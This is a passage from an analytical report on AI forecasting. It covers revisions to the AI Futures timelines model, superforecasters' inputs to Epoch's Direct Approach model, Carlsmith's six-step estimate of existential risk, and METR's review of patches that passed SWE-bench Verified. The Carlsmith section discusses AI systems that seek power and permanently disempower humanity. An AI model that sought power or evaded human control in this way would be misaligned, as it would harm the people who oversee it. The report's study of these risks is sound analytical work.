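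In the second version, the write-up showed a curve through past RE-Bench scores that predicted human-level performance between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation instead used date ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors agreed to make this clear and said that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the model. They defended adjusting the curve by judgement, though, because a curve fitted to the data alone would have levelled off at half the score that existing solutions had already reached. Titotal had also wrongly accused them at first of leaving their date ranges out of the write-up, and apologised because the ranges were in one of its tables.

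The authors had widely shared a graph that did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the simulation used 10 percent. Lifland compared the graph with runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that it didn't represent them. The authors also withdrew one of their arguments for faster growth, which relied on companies releasing models sooner after training them, after Titotal pointed out that earlier releases would make the underlying trend look steeper than it was.

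### What the critique couldn't settle

Titotal's broadest objection was that the data didn't support the forecast's curve over other curves. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's only 11 data points, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the alternative curve seemed less plausible to them, and that no such forecast could include every important factor and also have data for each. They thought their model was the "least bad" available and challenged critics to build a better one. Titotal declined, arguing that people should instead look for plans that would work under many outcomes.

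The two positions are compatible. If several curves fit equally well, the choice between them has to rest on something other than fit, which here was the authors' judgement. That judgement may be good, but a reader shouldn't count it and the simulation's output as two separate pieces of evidence. Lifland accepted that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs, but thought he had probably done so to some extent unintentionally.

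The authors paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. Their reply originally held that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but they later edited it to say that a significant change was plausible. Lifland has published the history of his median for AI that matches top human experts at practically all cognitive tasks:

| Date | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
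| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model's two versions gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a replacement model |

The critique can explain only part of the two-year move in July. Lifland had already revised the model before titotal published, moving the medians for a superhuman coder to 2029 and 2030. Titotal was also sceptical of early dates from the start, and a critic who thought the model's dates were too late might have found different faults.

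### Adjustments in opposite directions

The group announced its replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. It simulates how human programmers, AI agents and computing power together produce further progress, which makes the AI agents more useful. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires.

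According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model's dates for full coding automation were about three to five years later than the old model's. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for the later milestone of matching top experts was about 1.5 years earlier. He moved the second date earlier because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, both of which he expected to speed up progress. If he had simply thought the model was too optimistic, he would have moved both dates later.

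These adjustments had different amounts of support. The first rested partly on unknown mistakes, which nobody can look up, while the second named an omission that another forecaster could investigate and perhaps add to the model.

The model's inputs were also changing. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. An adjustment of a year and a half is therefore about as large as the change that three months of news produced.

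### Three ways to anchor the model

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost confidence in time horizons as the only guide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave two reasons: nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether it would be finite, and people still disagreed strongly about how much faster than exponential the trend would be. Titotal had criticized the old model on the second point.

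They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. They extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder.

The other, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In the simplest version of the method,

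months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
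| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32, not 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, not 2 | 44 |

The forecast now depends most on the present uplift, and little on the threshold that caused so much trouble with time horizons. The evidence about present uplift was poor. METR had measured it at 1.04 to 1.2 but thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated it at 4 in an internal survey. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value.

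### Accepting, doubting and lengthening

The three authors handled the August output differently. Kokotajlo almost accepted it, but he was slightly more confident than the model because all three anchors had given him about the same date, in his view "independently".

Kokotajlo also compared the model with the AI 2027 story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. Kokotajlo set his forecast one month earlier than the model's to allow for this.

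The three anchors are less independent than he suggests. He guessed the inputs for all three, and they all feed into one simulation of how fast effective compute will grow. If he is too optimistic about AI in general, all three answers will be too early but will still agree with each other. Lindley and colleagues' energy-crisis example had the same problem.

The authors tried not to look at the results while setting the inputs, to avoid choosing inputs that would give the answers they expected, though they accept that they may have been biased anyway. Lifland, however, had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he chose his uplift figures. Hiding the results makes it harder for forecasters to adjust each anchor to produce a date they favour, but it can't remove optimism that affects all their guesses.

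Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident. It gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60 and 80 percent. He thought progress might stall if AI's reliability and honesty improved more slowly than its technical skill, and he added some delay for unknown problems. He also had a reason to expect the milestone sooner, since early results from a new test suggested that AI was already as good as human experts at choosing promising research.

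For the period after the Automated Coder, Halstead adjusted the simulated runs themselves. The model ignores the automation of chip research, so he gave each run a random limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, on how long AI could take to reach the level of top experts. He also gave each run a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, to represent delays the model might have missed. Like the library analyst who changes an input instead of the final date, he had to make specific claims, which others can now dispute.

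Lifland again moved the model's forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress. He made a smaller allowance than in 2025 because the new model had been tested more. In April 2025, his median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he thought the model might be mistaken or leave something out. He now thought that 2030 "looks more right".

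The August update gave some support for expecting hidden faults to make the model too fast, since it corrected two such faults. The model had left out the time it takes to retrain an AI after improving its algorithms, and it had used an approximation that made progress speed up too much. But no AI had become a superhuman coder, so Lifland was comparing his old forecast with his current expectations rather than with an outcome.

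### The November surprise

Those expectations changed less than three months later. On November 5, METR published a report on the AI company Anthropic, estimating that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had in the past. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the August model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

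Every forecaster in the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of AI matching top experts at practically everything before 2028 between 35 and 65 percent.

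One of their methods kept the August model but threw away every simulated run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because it ruled out some of the runs in which progress was accelerating fastest. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

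Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were off. But an outcome to which the model gave such a low probability also raises the chance of a gross fault, as a gap of 60 visitors did at the library. Every run that passes the filter would contain that fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in both the inputs and the structure but reached no firm conclusion.

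The update reverses Lifland's verdict on his 2025 override, at least for now. Research includes coding, so if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a superhuman coder will have arrived by then too. In that case, the old model's forecast of December 2028 would be at least a year late, and Lifland's forecast of 2030 at least two years late. If 2030 means mid-2030, the model's forecast will be closer unless the superhuman coder arrives after about autumn 2029.

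Nobody can score either forecast yet, and doing so may be hard later too. The group has replaced the superhuman coder milestone with the slightly less demanding Automated Coder. Since August, its forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, whereas earlier ones were unclear about this. If governments or companies slow AI down, the outcome won't show which date was better.

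### How far to trust the new dates

METR's estimate is much less certain than a door count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the report as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but notes that Anthropic redacted some of the material. Other forecasters, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, have since moved their dates too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes these changes as responses to the same report, so the forecasters' agreement adds less support than it seems to.

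Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating too quickly, although he had largely confirmed METR's findings himself. Those findings concern how far AI has automated AI research, and he says they give no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that matches top experts in every field. People who expect that step to be slow usually think AI companies will struggle to collect data on work outside AI research, and METR didn't study that. He also thinks Anthropic's progress may owe a lot to having more computing power for experiments.

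His first point applies to the model as well as to the report. The AI Futures Model treats the step to the last milestone as one more stage of AI research, so faster research brings that milestone closer. A forecaster who doubts that assumption could accept the 2027 date for a superhuman researcher and still override the dates for every later milestone.

A more general weakness of Lifland's adjustment for unknown faults was that it went in only one direction. Moving a whole forecast later lowers the probability of fast outcomes, and the surprise in November was a fast outcome. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected too little progress. *AI 2027* overestimated progress in its measurable predictions for 2025. Because forecasts have missed in both directions,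 a forecaster who suspects a fault but can't identify it has better reason to widen the range of dates than to move its middle.

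## When people's own inputs imply a risk estimate they reject

The AI Futures forecasters usually adjusted the estimates from their own models by a year or two. The gap can be much wider when one group builds a model and another supplies the inputs. In 2022, superforecasters predicted how fast AI spending and training efficiency would grow. Those predictions, when put into a model of AI progress, imply a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent when asked directly.

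Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months predicting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

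### A model with borrowed inputs

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, entered the tournament's forecasts into a model from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The method comes from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. It relies on scaling laws, which describe how an AI's errors shrink as developers train it with more computation. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* works like this:

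1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI whose scientific papers an expert couldn't tell from human ones.
2. Project how much developers will spend on the largest training run each year, and how much computation that money will buy.
3. Multiply by the expected gains from better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware.
4. Count transformative AI as achieved once the total exceeds the requirement from step 1.

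The model is a simulation, so its chance of transformative AI by 2070 is the share of runs that reach the requirement by then.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34 to 91% | 6 to 11% | 6 to 20% |
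| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer for 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

Only the first three rows come from the tournament. Epoch supplied the rest, including the computation requirement, which depends partly on a poll of its own staff. The staff had to guess, among other things, how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one to recognise a machine's writing. Their middle guess was 53 times as much, with a range of roughly 10 to 290. Even the tournament's inputs were approximate. For example, the tournament had asked about efficiency in image recognition, while Epoch was interested in language models.

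The superforecasters' views on spending and efficiency therefore imply 53 percent if Epoch is right about everything else, but other models give different answers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) describes a similar exercise with Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computation needed from comparisons with brains and evolution. With the superforecasters' inputs, that model gives about a 20 percent chance that the necessary computation will be attainable by 2050, compared with 38 percent in Epoch's.

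### Why the two answers differ

The forecasters may not believe the model, and Hadshar thinks it very likely that they would reject its assumptions. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) highlights two of these assumptions: that an AI whose work passes for an expert's has acquired the expert's ability, and that the scaling laws will continue to hold.

Distrust would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. Suppose a superforecaster gives the model a probability p of being right, and puts the chance of transformative AI at q if it is wrong. Her overall estimate should be

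p × 53% + (1 − p) × q

Even if q is zero, an answer of 3.75 percent means that p is at most 7 percent. For the experts, the same calculation gives a p of at most 25 percent.

There were good reasons for some distrust of the model. Epoch warned that the output wasn't its authors' all-things-considered view. Three days after Hadshar's comparison appeared, Epoch fixed a bug that had made the computation requirement far too low in a small share of runs. It later revised its default growth rates, and the median date with its own inputs is now 2029 instead of 2036. In the caveats, Hadshar gives the model's outputs as 35 and 46 percent without explaining why they differ from the 53 and 65 percent in the main results, but the gap is large with either pair.

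The model's estimate and the survey answers were also about different events. In the model, transformative AI arrives when there is enough computation to train it. The survey question was whether the world economy would ever be more than 15 percent larger in one year than in any earlier year. A forecaster could expect enough computation and still doubt that such growth would follow, perhaps because of regulation or slow adoption. The answers rose to 13 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for experts when the question was instead about cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound change. The superforecasters also gave a 50 percent chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, which is close to the model's output.

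Some of the forecasters' answers contradicted one another. Superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance of growth above 15 percent by 2100, but a 3.75 percent chance of it by 2070. Experts gave 10 percent by 2100 and 16 percent by 2070. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. These contradictions are too small to explain a gap of 49 points, but they suggest that the forecasters did not work out their direct answers carefully.

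Definitions and distrust probably explain most of the gap, but nobody can say how much each contributes because the forecasters never saw the model. Epoch released it in May 2023, seven months after the tournament closed. In this report's terms, their 3.75 percent is therefore a first view, not an override. To learn more, someone would have to show the forecasters the 53 percent estimate, let them trace how it was calculated, and ask for a revised view.

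Epoch AI's review of earlier forecasts found that people's judgements often gave earlier dates than explicit models did. For example, one team with a strong forecasting record had a median of 2043, while Cotra's original model gave 2052.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

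| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The spending forecasts, which went into Epoch's model, did badly too. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million, and Epoch dates that training run to August 2022, before the tournament closed. For 2030, both groups expected only $100–180 million (Cotra and Piper, *Language models surprised us*, 2023). A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after discussion.

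Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 to show that the cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending therefore passed the forecasts for 2030 about four years early. A tenfold rise in a little over three years means the cost roughly doubled each year, compared with annual growth of 6 to 11 percent in the superforecasters' inputs.

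Correcting that input would push the model's output above 53 percent and widen the gap. It wouldn't show that the model is right about how much computation is enough or what happens afterwards. The scores do support the part of the model that extends past trends, since individual forecasters didn't beat simple trend extrapolation on the resolved questions.

These results don't show whose view of long-term risk to trust. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on existential risk. But people who underestimated three years of AI progress probably underestimated later progress too, which is a reason to think 3.75 percent was too low. A clearer test comes in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by then that human-level AI exists, and the domain experts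 gave 9 percent.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke into steps the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The report is about AI systems that are highly capable, can make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column covers the nine outside reviewers who gave a plain number for every step.

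| Step | Carlsmith | Product so far | Reviewers' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes feasible | 65% | 65% | 25–90% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 20–90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 0.1–80% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% | 10–90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 0.5–95% |
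| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50–98% |

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called these views rough and unstable. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the responses of twelve reviewers. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, 0.00002 percent, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the highest, more than 77 percent. Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he gave the third step a 0.1 percent chance and the fifth 0.5 percent.

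Soares objected to the steps themselves. Carlsmith's structure treats catastrophe as requiring six things to go wrong. Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right, so he merged most of the steps. Eli Lifland, whose timelines appeared in the last section, similarly wanted to start from what success would require. In principle, the two framings should give the same answer, but in practice they lead people to different numbers. Someone who assigns an 80 percent chance to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a 26 percent risk, but she gets a 74 percent risk if she instead assigns 80 percent to each of six requirements for survival.

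Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo also worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy". People estimating each step in turn may forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and may avoid very high probabilities, which makes the product too low. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Like the superforecasters, he rejected the figure his own inputs implied, in his case because he thought it was too low.

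### Uncertainty that seems to lower the risk

Few people are sure of numbers like these. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in which each probability can be a range instead of a single figure. With no uncertainty, the model gives Carlsmith's 5 percent. As the ranges widen, the median result falls to about 0.75 percent.

Allowing for uncertainty hardly changes the mean of the results. But an analyst checking how the 5 percent was calculated could easily think that it was an error and that allowing for uncertainty makes the risk one seventh as large.

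A version with two steps shows why. Suppose each step's probability is either 10 or 90 percent, with even odds, and the steps are independent. Each averages 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives a 25 percent risk. With the uncertainty included, there are four equally likely cases:

| First step | Second step | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
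| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median risk is 9 percent, but the mean is still 25. In general,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. If the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, no matter how wide the ranges are. In the project's model, the mean still falls slightly, because widening a range around a fixed median shifts its mean.

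The mean is the right figure because the question is how likely the catastrophe is. If there were 400 worlds, 100 for each row of the table, catastrophe would strike 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of them, or 25 percent. The median doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the last row, where 81 of the 100 catastrophes happen. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to count those catastrophes.

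Reversing the framing gives another sign that the fall is an illusion. If humanity survives only by solving two problems, with the same uncertainty about each, the median chance of survival drops from 25 to 9 percent, so the same uncertainty now seems to make catastrophe more likely.

For some questions, wider ranges change the answer. If a calculation estimates the number of other civilisations in our galaxy, the chance that we are alone is the share of the distribution below one. Widening the distribution increases that share.

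A careful analyst should also check whether the steps are independent. If the two steps in the example are always both high or both low, the risk is either 1 or 81 percent, and the mean rises from 25 to 41 percent. The project's model assumes independence, although its builders think the covariances are probably not zero.

The choice of calculation changes the reviewers' risk estimate by a factor of three with no change in anyone's beliefs, although nine people are a small sample. Averaging the nine reviewers' answers at each step and then multiplying gives a risk of about 6 percent. Multiplying each person's six answers and then averaging gives a higher figure, about 11 percent, because people who worried about one step tended to worry about others. The median of the nine products is 3.5 percent.

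### Doubting an argument because it is long

Some sceptics admit they can't find a particular flaw in an argument like Carlsmith's, but reject its conclusion because long, abstract arguments about the future often fail. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project reports that this objection is common, and suggests it helps explain why the tournament's superforecasters and experts kept disagreeing about AI risk while agreeing on many shorter-term predictions.

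The number of steps is a weak reason to lower Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate, because multiplying the probabilities already accounts for it, and lowering the result again would count it twice. His six probabilities have a geometric mean of about 61 percent, and their product is about 5 percent.

The sceptic may mean that the whole argument is mistaken in some way nobody has noticed. That is a fair worry, but a flawed argument doesn't settle whether the disaster will happen, as with the collider safety reports. AI could also cause a catastrophe by a route Carlsmith left out. Lifland gave 30 percent for the six steps and 35–40 percent for an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

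A record of similar predictions would turn general scepticism into evidence, but the result depends on which predictions count as similar. Some tournament teams argued that very fast growth is hard to sustain, which was wrong for AI spending. More doubt would have helped in climate technology, where superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A sceptic who picks the comparison after seeing the conclusion can usually find one that supports her.

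She also has to say how much the record should count. The project's model lets users weight Carlsmith's argument against general considerations like this one. If the general considerations suggest a 1 percent risk and get equal weight, the combined estimate is 3 percent, down from Carlsmith's 5. To reach 0.5 percent, a user would have to give his argument at most a tenth of the weight, even if the general considerations implied no risk.

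A sceptic should also take into account how an argument fares when people examine it. Suppose that one in 20 arguments of this kind is sound, and that a good review would find no serious flaw in 90 percent of sound arguments and 30 percent of unsound ones. Passing the review triples the odds that an argument is sound, from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, which raises the probability from 5 percent to about 14 percent. The sceptic can still think the argument is probably unsound. But if she returns to 5 percent after every successful reply, on the grounds that long arguments usually fail, she is using the same base rate repeatedly to protect her first view.

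Doubt is more useful when it is about a particular step. For example, forecasts of disaster may underestimate how hard people will work to prevent it, which is a reason to lower the fourth and fifth of Carlsmith's probabilities but not the first. A group of superforecasters who reviewed his report in 2023 disagreed with him in roughly this way. They gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three steps and much lower ones for the last three, including 5 percent instead of 40 for permanent disempowerment. Their overall estimate was 1 percent. Someone who wants to change their minds, or Carlsmith's, can look for evidence about whether people could regain control after a serious failure.

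That evidence may be slow to arrive. In a later project, forecasters who put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent worked with sceptics who put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

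## Maintainers who overrule an automated coding grader

People can check a verdict on a piece of code within an hour, but they must wait decades to check a forecast about 2070. AI developers measure their models' programming skill with automated graders, programs that mark the models' code as pass or fail. METR (2026) had experienced programmers review code that such a grader had passed. They would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for the programmers' own inconsistency.

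### What the grader checks

The grader belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task started as an issue, such as a bug report, that a programmer later fixed. The AI gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the grader runs two sets of tests that the AI never sees. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes before and after a correct fix, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch must pass every test in both sets.

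A project's maintainers, who decide which patches to merge into its shared code, have broader standards than a grader that only runs tests. Tests cover only the cases their author thought of, so a patch can pass them and still fail elsewhere. Tests of behaviour also don't show whether code is readable or easy to change.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that required a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings with several lines, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings would go there.

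### The maintainers' verdicts

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. They worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

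The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged when the issues were new, and approved only 68 percent. METR uses the term "golden baseline" for this approval rate on work already known to be acceptable, and divided each AI model's approval rate by it to correct the model's score. If the maintainers approved 34 percent of a model's patches, its corrected score would be 34/68, or 50 percent.

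After this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, the study can't show whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict.

The choice of judge also changed the models' time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes when the grader judged its work, but only about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR warns that the tasks vary too little in length for precise estimates. METR also found weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard, but the difference was not statistically significant when it included only models that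 were the best available at their release.

### Testing the correction

Dividing by 68 percent assumes that the maintainers wrongly reject acceptable AI patches as often as acceptable human ones. It also assumes that they never approve an unacceptable patch. Without those assumptions, the calculation is

share acceptable = (approval rate − b) / (a − b)

Here a is how often the maintainers approve acceptable AI patches, and b is how often they approve unacceptable ones. For a model with 34 percent raw approval, this gives:

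| Approval of acceptable AI patches (a) | Approval of unacceptable AI patches (b) | Share of patches that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 50% |
| 54% | 0% | 63% |
| 80% | 0% | 43% |
| 68% | 10% | 41% |

The values of 54 and 80 percent are roughly the ends of the 95 percent interval around a baseline measured on only 47 patches. METR didn't include that uncertainty in its margins of error.

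The maintainers may have been harder on acceptable AI patches than on acceptable human ones. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and they could sometimes have guessed from the style that a patch came from an AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated changes than human ones that had passed the same automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. An acceptable AI patch may also be closer to the borderline than a human patch that has already been through a review.

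A bias against AI patches would have to be large to explain the whole gap. METR's corrected and uncorrected gaps together imply that the grader passed about 58 percent of the AI patches on average and that the maintainers approved about 23 percent. If the grader was right every time, the maintainers approved only 39 percent of acceptable AI patches, compared with 68 percent of acceptable human ones. That is possible, but the maintainers didn't know who had written each patch.

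METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being ready. About 85 percent of the human patches met that standard, so it requires a smaller correction. Before any correction, the grader's scores were still about 24 points higher than the maintainers'. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher after seeing several patches for the same issue.

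The baseline matters even more for individual patches. If METR's assumptions hold, about three in ten of the maintainers' rejections of patches that had passed the grader were mistakes. A single rejection is therefore decent evidence against a patch, but far from proof. "Mistake" may be too strong a word, because the human patches in the baseline counted as acceptable only because another maintainer had once approved them, perhaps by different standards.

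### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing to fix the issue. A maintainer who says that a patch doesn't fix the issue is disputing the grader's verdict. But one who rejects a working patch because it ignores the project's conventions is applying an additional standard, like the lenient bail judge who accepted the risk scores but preferred to release more people.

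Both kinds of rejection were common enough to matter. According to METR's report, as quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of rejections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than its predecessor, but it also produced more patches that maintainers said didn't work. In the later Claude models, more of the remaining problems were about quality.

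Other researchers have confirmed by running code that the benchmark's tests let faulty patches through. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites a project called SWE-ABS that wrote stronger tests for the benchmark. Those tests rejected about 20 percent of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading entries.

METR's study differed from ordinary programming in several ways. The issues were old, and the maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally use. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. But the AI had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer objects. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

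The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so we can't apply the 24-point gap to today's models. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, commented that with AI capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that pace, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take about 8 to 16 months. In June 2026, the best model on FrontierCode, a benchmark that maintainers built to test whether code is fit to merge, scored 52 percent on the full set of tasks and 13 percent on the hardest third. Its creators wanted difficult tasks, though, so these scores don't show how often maintainers would reject ordinary AI patches.

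### Correct work that the grader fails

METR counted every patch that failed the grader as unacceptable. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent.

OpenAI looked for this kind of error in an audit it published in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of the tasks.

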